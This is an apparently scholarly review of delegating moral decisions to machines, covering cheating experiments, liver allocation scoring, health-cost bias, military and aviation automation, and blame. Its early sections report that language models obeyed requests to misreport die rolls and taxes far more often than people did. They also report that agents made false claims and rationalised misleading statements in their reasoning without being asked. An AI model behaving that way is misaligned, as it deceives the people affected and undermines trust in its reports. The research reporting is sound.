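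The researchers recruited another 975 people to carry out the instructions and offered them up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted. Neither the people nor the models knew whether an instruction had been meant for a person or a machine. Both nearly always obeyed requests for honesty. But when the principal wanted a six every time, with wording such as "please cheat for the maximum", 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. Many of the people who did not comply reported the true rolls and gave up their bonus.

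Of the 390 principals, 55 asked the machine to cheat fully. At these rates, human agents would have carried out about 23 of those requests and GPT-4 about 51. A company that replaced its human agents with GPT-4 would therefore get more than twice as much full cheating, even if its principals were no more dishonest.

The researchers then gave the 55 requests to four models. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of them, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. The researchers also tried three warnings. The mildest was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third was a ban on misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or at the end of the user's message.

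GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. The ban is hard to rely on there, because a user who wants to cheat won't add it, and a company adding it automatically would have to foresee every kind of cheating and write a ban for each.

The fourth study used taxes, because models and people might not treat a die-roll game for a few cents as a serious moral matter. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. GPT-4 complied with 61% of requests to declare nothing, and human agents with 26%. Both refused more often than in the die-roll game. This time principals wanted slightly more cheating from the machine, intending it to declare 83% of their income on average,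 compared with 85% for a human agent. Warnings generally helped again, and the ban in the user's message helped most.

People who delegate can also get dishonest results by choosing a dishonest agent. In a supplementary experiment, participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

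Köbis and colleagues attribute the machines' compliance to the absence of moral costs. A model has no self-image to protect, at least not in the way people do. Another possible explanation is that these models had learned to follow instructions and to refuse only the kinds of request their developers had thought of. This explanation makes it easier to see why a ban on one specific act worked better than a general appeal to integrity.

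### Models from 2026

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates of compliance are weak evidence of how the systems people use now would behave. Some experiments from November 2026 test newer models for dishonesty, but neither of the two described here repeats the die-roll or tax study.

*Trilemma* (2026) examined how agents acting for a user choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task. Four of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 5 made explicit false claims, as did two of 20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 of 140 on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. In tests on five of the models, about 30% of agents made false claims whether or not they were told never to lie on the user's behalf. Other agents misled people without making a specific false claim. About half of these first noted in their written reasoning that their wording conflicted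 with the evidence, then concluded that it was not a lie. A general rule against lying can do little to prevent conduct that the model doesn't classify as lying.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in 420 teams to see whether a teammate's conduct affected how often they cheated. When the teammate stayed silent, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did, and those on three other models cheated about 80% of the time. Asking how dishonest "machines" are in general is therefore no longer useful. A single test of one model is also unreliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol rarely made false claims in the first experiment but cheated every time in the second.

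In both experiments, agents were dishonest even though no principal had asked them to be. A principal might therefore get a dishonest result from an innocent instruction, which is a different danger from the one Köbis and colleagues measured. These rates don't show how often the newest models refuse openly dishonest requests.

### Whether the principal escapes punishment

People would have another reason to delegate if others blamed them less for what a machine did. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested this with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another person's payment. The agent was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other. The algorithm's error rate matched the participants', so neither kind of agent was better. The people affected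 could then raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

After a success, the amount people received did not differ significantly by who had done the work. After a failure, people in the algorithm group received an average of €1.30 if they had delegated to the algorithm and €0.85 if they had relied on their own answers. In the other group, delegating to a person brought almost no advantage, with an average of €0.83 for those who delegated and €0.73 for those who did not.

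Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people evade punishment, but their evidence is fairly thin. The difference in the algorithm group was only just significant (p = 0.041), and they did not directly test whether delegating to the algorithm brought a larger advantage than delegating to a person. Even after a failure, the average response was a small reward. If the result holds up, it adds a practical problem to the responsibility gap, because people knew that a particular person had chosen to delegate and were still more lenient.

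The participants didn't seem to foresee this leniency. In the algorithm group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of mistakes people thought they had made in the puzzles best predicted whether they delegated.

Experiments on whether people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine have had mixed results. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) used a version of the dictator game, in which one side decides how to split money and the other has no say. People who shared the decision with a machine felt no less responsible or guilty than people who shared it with another human. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman) let people involve ChatGPT when they divided $10 with a stranger. About 35% did, although it took them much longer, and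 they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. Because they had chosen to involve ChatGPT, it is hard to know whether it made them give less. But generous people were more likely to involve it, which counts against the explanation that selfish people chose the machine.

Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game about a danger shared by a whole group. One possible reason is that people who program an agent in advance have to commit to a plan, and can't hold back later if they see others contributing little.

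Putting a person in charge of the machine may not prevent selfishness either. In *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), people who were supposed to correct a machine's bad decisions took advantage of them instead. The researchers suggest reversing the roles, so that the human decides and the machine checks the decision. The EU's rules on human oversight assume that the overseer wants to stop a harmful decision, which is less likely when the overseer profits from it.

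### What people think a machine may do for someone

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various actions would be if a language model took them on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for giving the most common answer, so their answers reflect what they believed others thought, and they had little reason to try to appear unusually virtuous.

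In the first experiment, British participants rated eleven ways of splitting £10 in the dictator game, from keeping it all to giving it all away. They rated an equal split as the most appropriate whether a person or a model made it. But they rated eight of the splits as less appropriate when a model made them, with the largest gaps for giving £4 or £5. Even an equal split got a lower rating when it came from a model, although the recipient got the same fair share. Participants therefore seem to have objected to the delegation itself.

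The second experiment, in the United States, used the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. People did not think it less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for that person to do so. This suggests they are willing to let a machine enforce fairness, even if they would rather it didn't divide the money.

People thought it more acceptable for a human to reject a model's offer than a person's, but only when the offer was generous, at six or more out of ten. Rejecting a stingy offer was about equally acceptable whoever made it. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected the difference to be greater for stingy offers, as it would be if people wanted to punish machines for unfairness. Perhaps a very generous offer from a machine looks like an error that it would be wrong to exploit.

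### Whether aversion and delegation conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from asking people in different positions. Bigman and Gray's participants judged how a decision about someone else should be made, and Niszczota and Antoniou's rated a stranger's conduct. Hüholt and Szech's participants faced a hard choice themselves and could avoid making it. Someone can sincerely think that machines shouldn't make moral decisions and still hand an unpleasant one to a machine. Hüholt and Szech mention a similar split over self-driving cars, where people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but would rather not ride in one.

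The human alternatives to the machine also differed. Bigman and Gray compared a machine with a doctor, an officer or a parole committee, all of whom have training and a recognised right to decide. Hüholt and Szech compared it with a randomly chosen participant, who had neither. Someone could prefer a doctor to a machine and still prefer a machine to a stranger.

The die-roll experiments show what people do with a machine once they are using it, but provide little evidence about whether they like using it. About half of the participants in the second study declined to delegate. After trying every method in the third and fourth studies, 74% said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. Köbis and colleagues therefore suggest that people should always have the option not to delegate, or that not delegating should be the default.

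Gogoll and Uhl found that people were reluctant to delegate to a machine, while Hüholt and Szech found that they preferred to, although both studies used real tasks that affected others. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Gogoll and Uhl used calculations, which have right answers, so someone who delegates them can be shown to have chosen badly, whereas nobody can prove that the mosquito net was the wrong donation. Another possible explanation is that people have had several more years to get used to AI, though Feier and colleagues had already found no significant reluctance in 2019, with an algorithm that participants could see was as accurate as they were. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same people a calculation and a moral dilemma, offer the same machine and human delegate for both, and ask what they would think of someone else who delegated.

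## Case records of automated systems in use

The participants in the experiments on delegation risked a few dollars at most. When a health service or an air force relies on an automated system, the values built into that system can affect who lives or dies. Its use also produces monitoring reports, complaints and accident investigations, which outsiders can use to work out what the designers chose. The records of the UK's system for offering donated livers are unusually detailed.

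### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver, and 69 died in one year before getting one, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Until 2018, donated livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre's doctors chose patients by how badly they seemed to need a transplant. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme for livers from donors who have died of brain injuries. Emergency patients and a few other groups still come first. For most other adults, a computer ranks the compatible patients on the national list, and the patient at the top gets the first offer.

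The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service considered three goals for the ranking. It could have put need first and given each liver to the patient likeliest to die without one. It could have put usefulness first and chosen the patient who would live longest afterwards. It instead chose benefit, which combines the two, and measures it with a Transplant Benefit Score:

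score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the scheme's score as the difference between two estimates of five-year survival. The statisticians also stopped counting survival time at five years for anyone still alive on the waiting list. The score therefore measures how much life a transplant would add over the next five years and excludes any gain after that.

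An invented example shows how this limit can reverse the order of two patients.

| Expected years of life | 30-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years, without a transplant | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Within five years, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Gain within five years** | **0.4** | **2.5** |
| Over a lifetime, without a transplant | 12 | 2.5 |
| Over a lifetime, with a transplant | 35 | 15 |
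| **Gain over a lifetime** | **23** | **12.5** |

Under the five-year score, the 62-year-old is offered the liver, but a score that counted whole lifetimes would favor the 30-year-old, who stands to gain almost twice as much.

The lifetime ranking isn't obviously better. The 62-year-old will probably die soon without this liver, while the 30-year-old can probably wait for another. If a second liver arrives in time, both patients live, and the total gain is larger than if the younger one had gone first. But the younger patient's turn may not come, because new patients with higher scores keep joining the list. A young person can wait for years while getting sicker. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told BBC News that this deterioration makes a successful transplant less likely, and that some of these patients will die without one.

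The limit seems to have come from the available data. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes the developers' explanation that five-year data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. The reason was technical, but the choice had a large moral effect. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that the limit "diminishes the benefits for younger patients". Narayanan and colleagues note that the developers still did not mention this effect when they discussed the limit in a 2024 paper.

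Even the five-year predictions rest on little data, because most patients get a transplant, die or leave the list within two years. NHS Blood and Transplant therefore replaced the observed survival curve for a typical patient on the list with one estimated from other registries and published studies. Patients also tended to get transplants when their risk of dying was high. Dropping them from the data at that point would have made waiting look safer than it was, so in the original model the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list.

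### Fewer deaths and longer waits for the young

Researchers applied the score to 1,808 patients from a Scottish transplant unit. It predicted that a typical patient aged 60 or over would live 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one, compared with 861 and 1,573 days for a typical patient aged 25 to 49. The older group was no sicker on the standard scales of liver disease, but its typical score was nearly twice as high.

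Predicted survival with a transplant hardly differs between patients, because most patients of any age survive five years after one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon people will die without a transplant, which is close to measuring need, although the health service's chosen goal was benefit.

That may explain the scheme's main success. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Several of them helped design or oversee the scheme, but they based their finding on national registry data.

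Over a longer period, the improvement is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was between 6% and 12% in each period since the scheme began, compared with 10% to 11% before. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. The scheme also replaced regional sharing with national sharing on the day it introduced the score, so these figures can't separate the effects of the two changes.

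Liver allocation also shifted from younger patients to older ones, although the median age of adults joining the waiting list stayed between 54 and 56. BBC News reports that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than people over 60, and that the gap later grew to 156 days. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

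That is an exaggeration. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because they ranked first on the score, and another 285 by other routes. But these numbers don't show that young adults got a fair share, which depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were.

Olive McGowan, the organisation's chief nurse, defended the scheme to BBC News, saying it must stop people from dying on the list. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group". Both points are fair and together make a good case for ranking by need, but they are a weaker defence of this score. NHS Blood and Transplant also tells clinicians it expects the scheme to increase the years of life gained from donated livers, and a score that ignores every year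 after the fifth is poorly suited to that aim.

### A technical setting that moved livers between groups

The first version of the score also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. As a result, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, brought the fault to wider attention. The statisticians had built separate models for cancer and non-cancer patients from different groups of people, and nobody could see the problem by reading either model alone. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this separation caused the fault.

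A working group had already been looking for a remedy, and it tested 14 versions of the score on data from 1,194 real patients and 559 livers from 2018 and 2019. Readers can compare four of the versions using NHS Blood and Transplant's results paper.

| Version of the score | Patients who die or become too ill | Livers offered first to a cancer patient | Patient-years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing score | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
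| Newer data, earliest year as baseline | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Newer data, latest year as baseline | 45 | 21% | 3,740 |
| Version the group recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The baseline is the year whose survival rates the model uses as the standard for new patients. Changing this technical setting from the earliest year to the latest raised cancer patients' share of first offers from 3% to 21%.

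Cancer patients made up 21% of the waiting list, and the group rejected versions that gave them a share far below that or any higher. By the group's own estimates, the version it recommended would produce 200 fewer patient-years than the existing score and prevent only one more death or removal from the list. The group apparently thought fairer access for cancer patients was worth the loss, a moral judgment that no simulation could have settled.

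The group also knew that the change would favour older people, because cancer patients tend to be older. In the simulation of its recommended version, people aged 60 or over received 45% of the livers, compared with 38% in reality. They made up 33% of the list. With the update, which took effect in October 2022, the health service corrected one disparity but knowingly widened another. By Moor's standard, under which people and not computers should rank basic goals, this was at least a human decision, though the people who made it were mostly doctors and statisticians.

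Patients have since had more influence. In a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), several charities asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for NHS Blood and Transplant to share it openly. PSC Support represents people with a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood. PSC Support's *NLOS*, its later response to the draft of an official review, endorses a simpler score based on need, including quality of life, along with an appeals process and a calculator for patients. The draft also recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable.

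Removing age would not necessarily solve the problem, because the score could still favour older patients if other facts showed that they were likely to die sooner. Narayanan and colleagues think critics pay too much attention to the facts that go into such a score and too little to what it predicts. Narayanan and colleagues would rather see better data, or a requirement that the ages of recipients roughly match what society considers fair.

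The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the critique in *The Lancet*.

The wait for change has been longer than in a recent case involving hearts. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had ranked below adults for these hearts and waited five times as long, and that doctors and families had protested. A rule that puts children behind adults is easy to recognise as a value judgement, but the liver score contains no rule against the young, so people had to understand its five-year limit before they could object to it.

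### What doctors can still decide

Doctors still make several important decisions. They assess whether a patient should join the waiting list. When an offer arrives, the surgeon decides whether to accept it, normally within 45 minutes. But under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), in force from October 2025, a centre can accept a named offer only for the patient named in it. The surgeon cannot give the liver to a younger patient on the same ward, even if the surgeon thinks she needs it more. If the surgeon declines the offer, the liver normally goes to the next person in the ranking.

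Doctors have more discretion over livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped. The nearest centre gets the first offer and can choose any suitable patient on its list. These livers are about twice as likely to fail, but they accounted for roughly a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support calls this route a lifeline because it lets doctors help patients whom the score disadvantages. Centres can also choose who receives a liver that is offered on the fast track after every named patient's surgeon has declined it.

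For each liver that reaches the main adult list, the computer randomly chooses between two groups, with a 90% chance of picking patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer and a 10% chance of picking patients with certain other conditions. It then ranks the first group by score and the second by waiting time.

Liver allocation resembles level 5 on the ten-level scale for the surgeon who receives an offer, because nothing happens without the surgeon's approval. It is close to full automation for a patient further down the list, since no doctor has reviewed her case and decided that somebody else should have the liver. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had waited two years, found out by accident that an algorithm determined her place on the list. Narayanan and colleagues recount that her own specialists knew little about it, that no doctor could override her score,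 and that she had nowhere to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain the calculation, it repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand.

The health service can also take the decision back from the computer. From March to July 2020, during the first wave of the Covid-19 pandemic, it let transplant centres give an offered liver to any urgent patient.

### A US program that predicted spending

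The liver score predicts roughly the right outcome, but over too short a period. A program that many US hospitals used to find patients for extra care predicted the wrong outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Narayanan and colleagues call the study a classic demonstration of how a bad target can produce severe bias.

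The software estimated how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme that offered extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Patients with somewhat lower scores were referred to their doctors, who could recommend them for the programme.

The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than equally ill white patients, partly because they had more trouble getting care. Because the program used predicted costs to judge need, it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. At the cut-off for automatic entry, they had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity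 would raise the Black share of those who qualified automatically from about 18% to 47%. Doctors' recommendations corrected only a small part of the problem.

The researchers told the manufacturer, which confirmed the result on national data from 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then built a new score that predicted both health and spending, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

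This was a test on existing data, so it doesn't show how many patients later received better care. Counts of chronic conditions are also imperfect, because people with poor access to care may have illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. Still, the designers only had to choose a different target to make the repair, without a new kind of data or a more powerful method.

### Ten seconds to stop a missile

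In both medical systems, a score determined whom people considered. In other systems, the most important choice is whether the person or the machine prevails when they disagree in an emergency. The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to detect aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire at them. In the 2003 arrangement that Cummings describes, the computer would fire unless its operators objected within ten seconds.

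During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The system had classified the returning Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, but had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft changed course.

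This arrangement puts protection from incoming missiles first. A missile that gets through can kill many soldiers, so the designers accepted a higher risk of firing at something harmless. That could be the right priority under heavy missile attack, but the US Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic missile attacks in 2003. Under the threshold formula, the best point at which to fire depends on how likely a target is to be hostile and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A rule suited to one war can be much too aggressive in another, even if nobody's values have changed.

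The crews officially had a veto, but it was of little use without evidence that contradicted the computer. The battery that shot down the Tornado was waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the aircraft nearby. Without such information, more time would not have helped the crew.

### Airbus limits and Boeing's override

Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has built its airliners with hard limits. In normal operation, the computer will not let the aircraft stall, bank beyond 67 degrees or exceed a set structural load, whatever the pilot does with the control stick. Boeing used soft limits on the 777. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it. Airbus gives priority to staying within known safe limits, while Boeing leaves the final decision to the pilot in case of an emergency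 that its engineers did not foresee.

Supporters of Boeing's approach can point to a China Airlines 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive with a force of about five times gravity, twice the Airbus limit. The manoeuvre damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. The example is ambiguous, because hard limits might have prevented the roll that led to the dive.

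The hard limits have helped in some emergencies. When a captain landed an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had disabled both engines, he could hold the nose up without fear of stalling. Investigators also found the software had somewhat reduced his control over the nose just before the aircraft hit the water. In 2008, the limits caused an accident on a Qantas A330 when a faulty unit sent false readings and the flight computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. More than 100 people were injured.

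Boeing's principle that pilots have the final say can fail in practice when they don't know what the automation is doing. On the 737 MAX, the company added software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Pilots could counteract it and switch it off, so they still officially had the final say. But Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual and assumed that they would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In 2018 and 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after false readings triggered the software, and 346 people died.

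It is hard to tell from these accidents which company's approach is safer, because modern airliners of both kinds crash very rarely and differ in many other ways.

### A system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control from the pilot only for as long as it needs to avoid a crash. The US Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, climbs steeply and then hands control back. Pilots can override it at any point.

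The collision-avoidance system's developers explicitly ranked their aims: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an unnecessary climb could expose them to enemy fire or persuade them to turn the system off. The developers therefore made it act later than an alert pilot normally would. They accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes in return for very few false alarms, which is the opposite of the choice behind the Patriot.

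By early 2019, Lockheed Martin credited its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving seven pilots in six incidents. One was a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn and could not have approved or vetoed the system's action. The moral choice is easier here than in the other cases because the system nearly always does what the pilot would want, and no one else loses if it prevents the crash. By contrast, a liver that goes to one patient is not available to another, and a Patriot crew may have to risk their own lives to spare an aircraft.

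### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that after an accident, investigators and the public often blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the person absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the machine and its makers. This differs from a responsibility gap, where nobody seems fairly to blame, in that someone gets more blame than is fair.

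One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked its speed sensors, and without reliable data the autopilot and stall protection switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night and at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. One of them held the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Many accounts blamed pilot error. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but points out that automation had left them out of practice and then returned control at a very difficult moment.

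A 2018 crash in Arizona fits her account even better in some respects. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software failed to recognise that a pedestrian was crossing, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

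It was reasonable to hold the safety driver partly responsible, even if one accepts Elish's idea, because she had one main task and was not doing it. But the difference between her treatment and the company's supports the idea, since investigators also criticised Uber for not guarding against automation bias, the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention when a machine works well. Because this bias is predictable, a company makes a design choice when it relies on a person to resist it for hours at a time.

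The blame does not always stay with the operator. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing drew attention to what the crew had and hadn't done. After the second, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown examined the Patriot's classification rules, the crew's training and the missing equipment, as well as the decision to fire. Operators are perhaps most likely to take the blame when an accident happens only once, because a second crash with a different crew makes it much harder to believe that the pilots were solely at fault.

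### What case records cannot show

None of these records shows how common such failures are. Investigators study crashes, but they seldom study flights on which an automatic limit prevented one. An airline that knows of three accidents in which a pilot struggled against the computer still needs to know how often the computer stopped a pilot from making a fatal mistake. Auto-GCAS is unusual because its successes leave a clear record, but someone still has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered without it.

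Harm from automated systems can be hard to see. A plane crash is obvious, but a patient who waits an extra year for a liver may not know that a time limit in a formula caused the delay. Sarah Meredith discovered the liver score by chance, then found a calculator, built by a surgeon and his team, that let her test how age affected it. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify racial bias in a program only because they had both its scores and the patients' medical records. Most outsiders have neither, so the systems with the best-documented faults may simply be those that researchers were able to examine.

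Even a detailed record may leave the cause of a change uncertain, as with the fall in deaths on the liver waiting list. To separate the effects of the score and national sharing, NHS Blood and Transplant would have needed to introduce national sharing without the score in some places, which would have raised ethical problems. Simulations can hold the patients and livers constant, but they depend on the same uncertain survival predictions as the score.

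To estimate how often automated systems contain mistakes like these, researchers would have to choose systems at random, including ones that nobody had complained about, and get access to each system's target, data and results.

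## Surveys and interviews with designers, experts and the public

Outside researchers often find a value built into a system only after it has harmed people. A designer who recognised the value earlier could change it before anyone used the system, so it matters how often designers notice such values. They would then need a way to decide which values the system should follow, and many researchers have tried asking the public.

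### Blaming the computer

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, asked whether people who blame a computer for a mistake really mean it. They interviewed 29 male computer science students in California for an hour and a half each. In one story, a computer error gave a cancer patient too much radiation. In another, a computer that rated job seekers rejected a qualified worker. The computer worked alone, under someone with little authority or expertise (such as a hospital orderly), or under an expert in charge (such as the patient's doctor).

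Most of the students (79%) thought that computers make decisions, and 45% thought that computers have intentions. On average, 21% blamed the computer for the error. This share did not differ significantly between a computer working alone and one working under a doctor, but at most six students blamed the computer, so the interviews could easily have missed a difference.

When the students blamed the computer, 96% of their reasons concerned its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% of their reasons concerned negligence or another failure to meet a reasonable standard. Students who blamed the computer may therefore have meant only that it caused the harm, as we might blame a faulty brake. Cummings cites these interviews to support the moral buffer, arguing that people who see the computer as an agent may feel less responsible. But the students were judging other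 people's cases, so their answers don't show that anyone felt less responsible for their own actions.

One student, who denied that computers really decide, came closest to describing a built-in value. The student called a computer's choices "decisions that somebody else has made before and programmed into the computer". An engineer can believe this about computers in general without noticing which decisions somebody made in a particular program.

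### What the public thinks about bias

Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018) reports that 58% of American adults thought computer programs would always reflect their designers' biases, while 40% thought programs could make decisions free from human bias. Half of those under 30 thought such unbiased decisions were possible, compared with 34% of those aged 50 or over. The survey included 4,594 people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public attitudes toward algorithms shaped by privacy concerns, desire for ‘human element’*.

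The 40% may be right, because most people probably take "bias" to mean something like prejudice. A screening program could be free of prejudice and still treat a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Popular Science's *Algorithms aren't all created equal* also criticises the survey for not distinguishing rules that people write from rules that a program learns from data. A designer's prejudices could plausibly get into the two kinds of rule by different routes.

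Pew also described four systems and asked people to explain in their own words why each was or wasn't acceptable. One was a score that companies would calculate from many kinds of personal data to decide whom to offer loans. An 80-year-old man objected that "someone has made a decision about the relevance of certain data", which describes well how values enter through the choice of features, but few people put it that way. Of those who found the loan score unacceptable, 26% mentioned privacy and 15% mentioned unfairness or discrimination. Of those who objected to a score for parole decisions, 9% mentioned bias or profiling. Far more people agreed that programs are biased when the survey suggested it than raised the point themselves. People may have left bias out only because they had stronger objections, but a company that waits for customers to complain about bias may not receive many complaints.

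People also distinguished between whether a system works and whether it is fair. Just over half (54%) thought the loan score would be effective, but only 32% thought it would be fair to consumers. For the parole score, 61% of Black respondents expected it to be unfair to prisoners, compared with 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic respondents.

A later survey by Pew Research Center (2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of AI experts. Both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would be too weak. Only 44% of the experts thought that designers take women's perspectives into account, and fewer said the same about Black or Hispanic people's, according to the news report *AI experts are optimistic but Americans are wary Pew survey shows* (2025). The experts' beliefs may differ from what designers do, but their answers suggest that many people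 in the field already think some users' interests get overlooked.

### Measuring moral sensitivity at work

Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020) includes a review, written with Katie Shilton, of 108 studies of professionals' moral sensitivity. Boyd and Shilton divide what they call ethical sensitivity into recognition (noticing a problem), particularisation (working out the details of the situation) and judgement (deciding what to do). Their definition is broader than Rest's, which treats judgement as a separate component.

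Researchers most often measure recognition of ethical problems by giving people a short written case and counting the problems they list. Some also record how soon people mention one. In ten of the studies, researchers asked outright whether a case raised an ethical issue, which is a weak test because the question can prompt people to notice the issue. Other researchers start an interview with general questions and gradually make them more direct, so that people can bring up ethics before the interviewer does. In a test for dental students, participants continue a conversation with a patient, then explain their responses, the patient's interests and how someone might argue against those responses.

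Most of these studies concerned fields such as medicine, accounting and teaching. Boyd and Shilton criticise them for almost always treating sensitivity as a fixed individual trait, when it may be a skill people can learn or may depend on the team. Designers usually work in teams, so an engineer who would score badly on a written case may work with a colleague who raises ethical concerns. Shilton uses the term "values levers" for working practices that get a team talking about ethics. For instance, developers who test a location-tracking app on themselves may start to worry about how much it records.

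Boyd also tested whether better documentation helps engineers notice problems. A datasheet answers standard questions about a dataset, such as why someone collected it, what it contains and which uses suit it. Boyd gave machine learning engineers an unfamiliar set of facial recognition data and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Those who had a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one, and relied on it heavily to understand what they had found. According to a summary by Mishra (2021), the study included 23 engineers, and all but one of those with a datasheet opened it.

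This is encouraging because the participants were real engineers doing something close to their normal work. But there were only 23 of them, and people may take more care when a researcher is listening. A datasheet also includes only what its writers thought to record. A datasheet for the US care-management program could have contained an accurate description of the spending records but no warning that spending was a poor measure of need.

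### From noticing to acting

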